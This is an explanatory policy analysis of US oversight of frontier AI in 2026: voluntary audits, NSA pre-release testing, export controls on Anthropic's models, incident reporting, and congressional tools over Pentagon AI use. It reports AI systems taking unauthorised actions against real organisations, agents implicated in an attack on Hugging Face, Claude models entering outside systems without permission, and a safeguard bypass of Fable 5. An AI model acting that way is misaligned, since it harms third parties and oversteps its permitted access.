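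Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, four of the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks, did not sign the Accord. The Accord also covers only part of what can go wrong in military use. For example, an auditor could confirm that a model never hacked anything without checking whether an officer had time to question the model's ranking of buildings.

### A task force with two jobs

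Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) names three other leaders: Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

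According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report on the opportunities and risks of AI. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to assess risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks in biology and other fields with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models.

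Those are sensible subjects, but the task force's stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". If the evidence suggested that American developers should slow down, recommending this would appear to conflict with that mission. Several members also have other interests in what the task force concludes. Michael's department buys the models and fell out with one of their developers. Kupor is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which helped finance the campaign for light regulation.

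The United States has combined these jobs before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that promotion had weakened regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a separate body.

The task force's members can see classified evidence and give orders to agencies, whereas people in power might ignore an independent panel's report even if it were better. Clayton also regards American leadership as a form of safety. These are stronger reasons for the task force to decide how the government responds to risks than for it to judge how large those risks are, especially if outsiders cannot check its evidence.

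### The Commerce Department and the UK institute

Two civilian government bodies had already tested frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

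CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. NIST says companies often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers see what someone could do with a model after getting around its protections. This is an achievement for a voluntary scheme, and a company that feared punishment might share only what the law required.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not require anyone to publish test results. CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so an administration could close or redirect it without asking Congress. One director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to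 Anthropic, his former employer, even though he had given up his shares in the company. A tester needs protection from conflicts of interest, but a director who can lose the job within days over a company's quarrel with the government is not very independent of the government.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science ministry and also depends on companies' cooperation. It cannot block a release, but it publishes uncomfortable findings. In August it disclosed that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cybersecurity tests the month before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate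 incidents. The disclosure embarrassed both the institute and the developers.

### Order 14409 and the NSA

In June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, gained a central role in testing AI models. Trump had planned to sign a broader executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Officials cut the proposed period for reviewing a model from 90 days to 30, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

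Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The order states that its section on these measures does not authorise compulsory licensing.

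The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging cyber capabilities, since few other bodies know as much about breaking into computers. Secret test questions also make sense, because developers could train their models to pass published ones. But the NSA could also use the capabilities it tests for, and it might want a model that proved very good at entering foreign networks. The order provides for restrictions on how the government uses the models it receives, but the public cannot see what officials and companies have agreed.

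By August the NSA wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The White House went through the testing framework with leading companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

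Nolan pieced together some of the framework's contents from people familiar with the process and other press reports. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it would miss the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. During the review, developers' own employees would have limited access to the model, which could reduce the danger from companies using powerful models internally before anyone outside has examined them.

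The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Advocates of stricter rules and advocates of lighter ones both complained that companies not involved in the arrangement could not know what the government expected of them.

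### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff in the United States, access to either version. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

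Anthropic and the administration agree that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that their report reached the government, but they disagree about how serious the finding was. Administration officials said that the method gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method allowed only routine defensive work. It adds that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the report's one example of how to exploit a flaw.

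CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* agrees with Anthropic that the capabilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge. This makes the company's account more plausible, although the main public evidence is Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a strong interest in the result.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had not taken the government's concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Both accounts come from unnamed people, so outsiders cannot tell which side was unreasonable. But in both accounts, officials first made a request, then moved to compel the company when its response did not satisfy them.

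On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help with testing. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

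The legal basis for the controls was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some in Congress think it now lacks that power.

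### Whether "voluntary" is the right word

Testing under Order 14409 is formally voluntary, but the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used such powers against a new model. Multiple sources told FOX Business that officials had warned Anthropic that the model's release would be the order's first test case.

On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, wording that an official would use to describe a licence.

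Anthropic had other reasons to cooperate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry if the government could switch off its models at will (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The government can reply that it used the controls once, for less than three weeks, over a specific finding, and that holding a power in reserve for emergencies does not make every test compulsory. Fire inspectors also hold a power in reserve, but they enforce a published code, and owners can appeal their decisions.

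The word "voluntary" is therefore misleading for developers of leading closed models. They face something close to a licensing system, but without the published conditions, deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls in the George W. Bush administration, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. The scheme is probably voluntary for smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, since it seems unclear whether they can join it at all.

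### How quickly companies report incidents

The Accord depends on companies noticing their own failures and telling someone. Several incidents in 2026 showed how long that can take.

One incident involved unauthorised access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered it in August, and the government received notice in September, at least two months after the access occurred. Much of that delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened, so even a perfectly honest company could not have reported the incident promptly.

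The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers later traced the events leading to the attack back to early May. On 26 August two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports alongside OpenAI's. Independent accounts are a valuable check on a company's version of events, but OpenAI had no general duty to let outsiders write them.

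By 10 September, Anthropic had also reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a similar incident, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Competing companies' willingness to publish such embarrassing facts is evidence that self-reporting can work. But outsiders know only about the incidents that companies found and chose to reveal, so they cannot calculate what share remains hidden.

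A legal duty to report would help with only part of this problem. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The deadline begins only when the company discovers the incident. The definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not cover a break-in that hurt nobody.

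To discover breaches sooner, a company has to keep good logs and search them. An auditor could test this by staging a harmless simulated breach and counting the days until the company notices it.

### When a company pays its own auditor

Under the Accord, each company hires the auditor that will assess it. Companies have long hired and paid the accountants who check their finances, and that history shows that the arrangement can work and how it can fail.

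An auditor paid by its client has a reason to be lenient, because the client may not rehire it after a harsh report. The temptation grows if the auditor also sells the client other services. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon stopped auditing public companies.

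Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the same client, and set up a public board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Companies still pay for their audits. The Accord's board committee resembles the first of these reforms, but the other two have no equivalent.

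Experimental evidence suggests that auditors can report much more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors hired by factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

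The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. An inspector can repeat a smoke reading, but two AI evaluators may reasonably disagree about what to test. This is a reason for stronger safeguards against leniency in AI audits, because a lenient auditor can more easily defend the result as a judgement call.

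The government could borrow the Gujarat design without paying for the audits itself. The six companies would pay into a common fund, an independent body would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. Finding enough qualified people with no ties to a frontier developer would be harder.

### Audit laws, inquiries and lawsuits

States have begun to make some of these checks compulsory. Illinois requires safety audits of frontier developers, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. These laws address different weaknesses of the Accord. Illinois prevents companies from dropping audits when they become inconvenient, while California tries to ensure that auditors are competent. California's process could also become a modest counterpart to the board that inspects financial auditors,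 if the state is willing to reject firms that do poor work.

These laws do not give states access to classified networks. An audit in Illinois might find a fault in a commercial model that the Pentagon also uses, which would be useful, but the auditor could not find out what the Pentagon's version had done.

The FTC, by contrast, investigates particular conduct. Ferguson opened an inquiry into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents, which is more than anyone can demand under the Accord.

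The inquiry may also give the Accord some indirect legal force. The FTC has long treated a broken public promise as a deceptive practice if it misled consumers. A company that advertised independent audits and then arranged none could face an FTC case, even though the Accord creates no legal duty. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it.

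Ferguson also helps lead the task force, so he is investigating some of the companies whose cooperation it needs. He has warned that large companies may use safety fears to win rules that keep out smaller rivals. The worry is legitimate and shows that he is not simply repeating the companies' arguments. But a separate investigator would not have to balance the two roles.

Governments can also sue, as California has done with OpenAI. The state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, but a settlement can end a case before the public learns much.

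### Do voluntary schemes move faster?

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that legislation is too slow for a technology that changes every few weeks. Companies can agree to a new test at a meeting and revise it when the next model appears. They may also share more with a tester than with a regulator who could punish them, as CAISI's access to models without safeguards suggests.

| Measure | Start | In effect | Time taken |
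|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 (compulsory) | Release on 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3 days |
| Testing framework (voluntary) | Order on 2 June 2026 | Companies agreed on 4 August 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Accord's minimum standards (voluntary) | Signing on 29 September 2026 | Due by 31 January 2027 | About 18 weeks |
| California's frontier AI law (compulsory) | Bill introduced in January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | About a year |

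The voluntary schemes were faster than California's law, but the export controls were much faster than either. Compulsory measures are slow mainly when legislators first have to create the power to impose them. A regulator that already has the power can act within days, but then risks acting too hastily.

Companies may also fail to carry out measures they have agreed to. The Biden administration obtained safety commitments from leading AI companies in July and September 2023, including a promise to have outsiders test their models. Three years later, some of the same companies promised outside checks again. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. These scores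 could be too low, because companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security.

Voluntary cooperation also carries legal risk. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise concerns under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Legislation could remove that risk by stating which safety agreements are lawful.

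A law could require an audit before release and let a technical body update the tests for each generation of models, much as financial law requires audits but leaves most accounting rules to specialists. The law would still take time to pass, but later changes to the tests could be as quick as those in a voluntary scheme.

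## What Congress can require, fund and investigate

Only Congress can pass a national law requiring audits of frontier developers. Members of both parties have proposed audits, incident reports and pre-release tests, but none of these proposals has become law, as Tam notes in *United States*. Congress can also act without a new AI law. It controls the Pentagon's budget, can force companies to hand over documents, and has its own audit body, the GAO.

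### Four ways to reach a contract

A statute can ban a use of AI, require a test or set contract terms, and neither the Pentagon nor its supplier can negotiate it away. Congress has overruled the Pentagon on large matters before. War on the Rocks, an online defence policy magazine, cites the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the joint military command despite the department's objections. A law on AI could require every targeting tool to log its suggestions and what the officer did with them.

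Congress can also attach conditions to money, because the Constitution forbids the government to spend what Congress has not appropriated. These conditions often appear in clauses that begin "Provided, That". The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill from November, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), uses one to reserve $42,156,000 for a single partnership programme, out of roughly $11.5 billion for Army National Guard personnel. A similar clause could reserve money for testing AI or forbid spending on untested models.

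Committees can investigate by subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1927, and it covers private companies as well as officials. A committee could demand the signed version of OpenAI's disputed agreement with the Pentagon and question its negotiators under oath about whether they accepted "minimal refusal rates".

The GAO can read an agency's records and examine how a programme works. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and the president alone cannot dismiss them. For prototype projects under other transaction agreements, a looser kind of contract, the law generally requires agreements above $5 million to let the GAO examine participants' records, with exceptions for some companies that don't otherwise accept government audits. But the GAO can only recommend changes. By its own count, agencies carry out about 70 to 75 per cent of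 its recommendations within four years, by which time the leading AI model would typically have changed about 30 times.

### From a funding condition to a change in practice

Suppose Congress wants the Pentagon to test every new version of a model that ranks targets. A sentence in a spending bill could bring this about as follows:

1. The appropriations committees write that no money in the bill may pay for such a model until the operational testing office has tested that version and sent them the result. The president dislikes the clause but signs the bill, because a veto would leave the Pentagon short of money.
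2. The Pentagon's finance staff tell every command about the restriction. An official who spends money in defiance of it breaks the Antideficiency Act, and the department has to report the violation to Congress.
3. Contracting officers add a clause requiring the developer to supply each new version for testing. The developer agrees because the Pentagon could not otherwise pay for the update.
4. The testing office runs its trials and reports to the committees, and only then does a military unit switch to the new version.
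5. The GAO later compares payment records with test reports and tells Congress about any version that skipped its trial.

The testing office has lost about half its staff, so Congress would also have to pay for more testers. Otherwise, the condition would mostly keep old models in service. Congress would also need to define what the condition covers, because the Pentagon might try to avoid it by describing a targeting tool as analysis software.

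Congress has used funding conditions against a Pentagon data programme before. In 2002 the public learned of Total Information Awareness, a research project to find terrorists by searching data such as travel records and credit card purchases. In February 2003 Congress blocked further spending unless the Pentagon reported on the project's costs, legal basis and effects on privacy. It also barred the Pentagon from using the system on Americans without congressional approval. The Pentagon reported in May and changed the project's name to Terrorism Information Awareness. Congress ended the funding in September, but it made an exception for some foreign intelligence tools, and journalists later reported that parts of the research had continued at the NSA.

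Congress can also impose a milder condition that puts pressure on officials without stopping a programme. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the Senate version of this year's defence policy bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The penalty is small, but it falls on the people responsible for the delay and does not deprive troops of equipment.

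### AI in the 2027 defence bill

The House passed its version of the NDAA for fiscal 2027 in July 2026, but the Senate has not passed one. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). On 14 July, a motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran and the bill's overall cost.

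The Senate's AI provisions are therefore still a committee proposal. Some of the House provisions below also come from the committee stage. The final column lists enacted laws.

| | Senate committee text | House text | Law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Staff must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and people must be able to supervise systems and stop them | Committee stage: the Pentagon must update its own policy and extend it to mission planning and target selection | The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09 |
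| Testing and deployment | The operational testing office must check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt | Committee stage: a framework for bringing models into use rapidly, which also covers security and governance | Operational tests for major programmes |
| Reporting | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Passed: a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Yearly reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys |

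The committees differ mainly in who would write the rules. The Senate committee would put requirements into law, while the House committee would tell the Pentagon to revise its own policy, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Pentagon could later change that policy. But the House committee's approach is better aimed at tools like the one in the hypothetical strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that lawmakers were worried about AI that generates target lists and operational plans, which rules on autonomous weapons may not cover.

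The Senate text would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, the Arms Control Association reports. If this requirement covered software that only ranks targets, an investigator could find out why a model had ranked the shelter first. The best final bill would combine the Senate's record-keeping requirement with the House's coverage of target selection.

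Neither version would slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI much. The Senate committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. In the House, a draft from an Armed Services subcommittee would set up a central repository of test facilities, including university and commercial ones. That could speed up testing, which would help the department adopt AI sooner and more safely.

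#### Nuclear weapons, surveillance and waivers

The Senate committee would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In the NDAA for fiscal 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise human control over nuclear weapons, which is weaker than a ban. The proposed ban does not cover the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to prohibit in a separate bill. A model could still recommend what a missile should hit, as long as a person decided to launch it.

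The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills, according to the Arms Control Association. A general promise to protect Americans' privacy might not cover purchased location data.

The committee would also write into law the existing review of autonomous weapons, which the deputy secretary can waive in urgent cases. A similar stand-alone bill before Congress requires human supervision and a means of stopping an attack, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". That flexibility would help the designer of a ship-defence gun that has only seconds to fire, but a careless designer could use it as an excuse.

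#### Where the bill stands

At the start of December, leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final version, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected them to settle it along with the Pentagon's funding, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. Temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

Negotiators often drop provisions at this stage. Last year they left out a proposal to override state AI laws even though President Trump supported it, MeriTalk reported. But they created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to produce long-range forecasts, according to Fox News' *Congress unveils $900B defense bill targeting China*. Negotiators can agree on a study more easily than on a ban, so the incident repository may be more likely to survive than strict limits on use.

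The AI provisions also compete with other additions for attention. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties are pushing to attach limits on chip sales to China, with support from both parties' leaders in the House. If Congress passes no bill before its term ends on 3 January, all these texts lapse and the new Congress must start again. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so some version will probably become law, though perhaps not the current one.

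Human control over weapons has some support in both parties, which still gives some reason for optimism. The Senate text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its own draft.

### Bills about the developers

Other proposals concern how developers build and test their models. The original version of the FRONTIER Act had one sponsor from each party, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, that version required incident reports within 72 hours and a public registry of large developers. Three of its four definitions of a critical incident did not require anyone to have suffered harm, so they could cover near misses. It also required the GAO to report every year on whether auditors were independent of the companies they audited.

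Trahan has since reworked the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement.

People who agree on the need for federal rules disagree about how those rules should treat state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal safety framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state laws. His objection would apply less to Trahan's new version, which would let states keep stricter rules.

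On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. States could adopt stronger protections. The announcement contains no rules on military use. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the bill's text.

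These bills would help military overseers only indirectly. If a company had to report a fault in its commercial model within 72 hours, a Pentagon unit using a related version would also learn of it. But the company could comply with either bill while an agency used its model to profile Americans. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a separate proposal in the U.S. Congress, would set up government tests, partly to give members evidence of their own so that they depend less on what companies tell them.

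### Why members often know too little

The president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the eight, attended a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could not evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and secrecy rules stopped him from consulting his staff. He kept a sealed copy to prove that he had objected. The public learned of the programme from a newspaper more than two years later.

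A similar briefing on AI could go even worse, because a member would need to know which version of a model an agency had tested and how. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 staff, until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The GAO has since set up a science and technology team, but that team has to cover AI along with subjects as varied as vaccines and nuclear waste. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to consult contacts in industry and intelligence when an AI system fails, which could help them react quickly. But a caucus has no subpoena power, and the industry contacts may have a stake in the answers they give.

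Responsibility for AI is also spread across many committees. In the location-data case, the judiciary committees would handle a warrant requirement, the armed services and intelligence committees would both oversee the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, and the appropriations committees would control the money. An agency can limit what it tells each committee to the part that committee handles.

A single committee on AI could assemble the whole account. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House in January, did not rule one out. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own powers. These leaders have a reasonable argument, because members who already know the Pentagon's budget would start with an advantage over newcomers. Existing committees could use that knowledge in a joint investigation if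 they agreed to share classified evidence.

Even a well-informed member of Congress may not want to act. War on the Rocks argues that Republicans have largely accepted the administration's control of the Pentagon because they fear losing primary elections. Several Republican incumbents did lose this year after Trump endorsed their opponents. Democrats may be equally reluctant to investigate a president of their own party, so oversight could lapse whenever one party controls both Congress and the White House.

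### What the Church Committee uncovered

In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies, a month after the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied illegally on Americans. Senator Frank Church led the inquiry. His committee had about 150 staff, interviewed some 800 people and published its final report 15 months after the vote.

One of its discoveries is particularly relevant to AI companies. Since 1945, three telegraph companies had secretly given the government copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States. By the early 1970s, NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 messages a month. There was no contract that could have been published or court order that the companies could have challenged. In 1947, Defense Secretary James Forrestal had assured executives that they would not be prosecuted or exposed, at least while that administration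 was in office.

The committee revealed this programme, known as SHAMROCK, over President Ford's objections. It also described the FBI's campaign to disrupt political groups and CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up the surveillance court.

This was a great success for congressional investigation, but it came very late. The programme had been collecting telegrams for 30 years, and the new law came 33 years after it began. It also took a newspaper story to prompt the inquiry. Conditions were unusually favourable, because Richard Nixon had resigned only months earlier and many members of both parties distrusted the executive branch.

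The greater danger is that no one opens an inquiry, not that an inquiry takes too long. The Church Committee's took fifteen months, which is faster than the history suggests but about nine times the median lead of a frontier model. A committee that published findings along the way, as Church's did, could still influence policy well before its final report.

### When the White House tells companies to ask first

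On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult his administration about requests they receive from Congress. They must withhold communications that the White House considers privileged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14438 also requires agencies to consider cancelling the contracts of companies that disobey, or barring them from future work.

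The White House says it is protecting confidential deliberations from lawmakers who harass private companies. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, and a frank email between a company and the president's staff may deserve some protection. But a developer's test results are hard to describe as the president's communications. A rule that lets the White House see every request first also gives officials time to prepare a defence, even when nothing in the documents is privileged.

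A contractor that receives a subpoena now risks being held in contempt of Congress if it refuses and losing its government business if it complies without permission. After what happened to Anthropic, AI companies have good reason to take the second risk seriously.

A similar dispute arose in 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for records of the government's requests for warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule for either side and told Congress and the executive branch to negotiate, and they eventually settled. Congress can therefore get some of what it wants in such a dispute, but only after a long delay.

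The administration has also resisted laws that Congress has passed. War on the Rocks reports that the administration claimed Congress had no authority to impose some limits in the fiscal 2026 NDAA and refused to follow other directions. The article concludes that Congress cannot legally enforce its statutes against a disobedient executive and has to rely on funding, oversight or impeachment. This is mostly right about Congress itself, but other parties can sometimes sue. Anthropic won its California case partly because Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required. However, when the executive fails to send a required report to a committee, there is usually no injured party who could sue.

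### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January they will choose what committees investigate and be able to issue subpoenas without Republican votes. They have promised to examine AI companies' safety incidents, government surveillance tools and chip exports. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expects close scrutiny of Pentagon contracts from the first two years of the Trump administration.

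When Representative Robert Garcia asked officials in November to preserve documents, White House counsel Will Scharf replied that Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel anyone to comply. That objection will no longer apply in January, when Democrats take the majority. But Scharf has also told agencies to get White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, so officials may still arrive late or say little.

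The new majority will have strong bargaining power over funding. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that the administration's $350 billion defence package, which included its request for AI infrastructure, appeared to have reached a dead end by early December. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that Democrats were already using the temporary funding talks to seek a ban on spending for offensive operations against Iran, with an exception for self-defence. They could similarly demand a condition on AI, though each extra demand makes agreement harder.

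| Step | Votes needed if all members vote | Republican votes Democrats would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Trump can therefore stop almost any standalone AI bill he opposes. A condition inside a defence or spending bill is harder to veto, because he would also have to reject money and programmes he wants.

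A majority also does not guarantee that subpoenas work. If a witness defies one, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to punish a contractor for following the president's order. Congress can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that can take years. The House subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and questioned him in June 2021, about 110 weeks later. The leading AI model would typically change almost 16 times in that period. Companies may cooperate more readily than White House aides, because they want favourable laws from Congress as well as contracts from the Pentagon.

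### Whether detailed laws would hamper commanders

Military officials can argue that lawmakers should not decide in advance how an officer fights. A rule that suits a drone strike may be dangerous for a crew under missile attack, and Congress could not amend it in time. A law that required a particular control panel design in 2027 might also prevent a safer one in 2029.

These are good reasons to write laws about results and records. An officer loses no time when software logs its own suggestions, and a duty to report a failure begins after the danger has passed. The objection is much stronger against a rule requiring a person to approve each shot, but the Senate committee did not propose such a rule.

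Waivers can deal with emergencies that lawmakers did not foresee. Since the 1980s, the law has required realistic firing tests on major weapons and vehicles that carry troops. The defence secretary can waive a full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must explain how the Pentagon will assess the system instead. A similar rule for targeting models would let a commander use an untested version in an emergency, provided a senior official signed for the decision.

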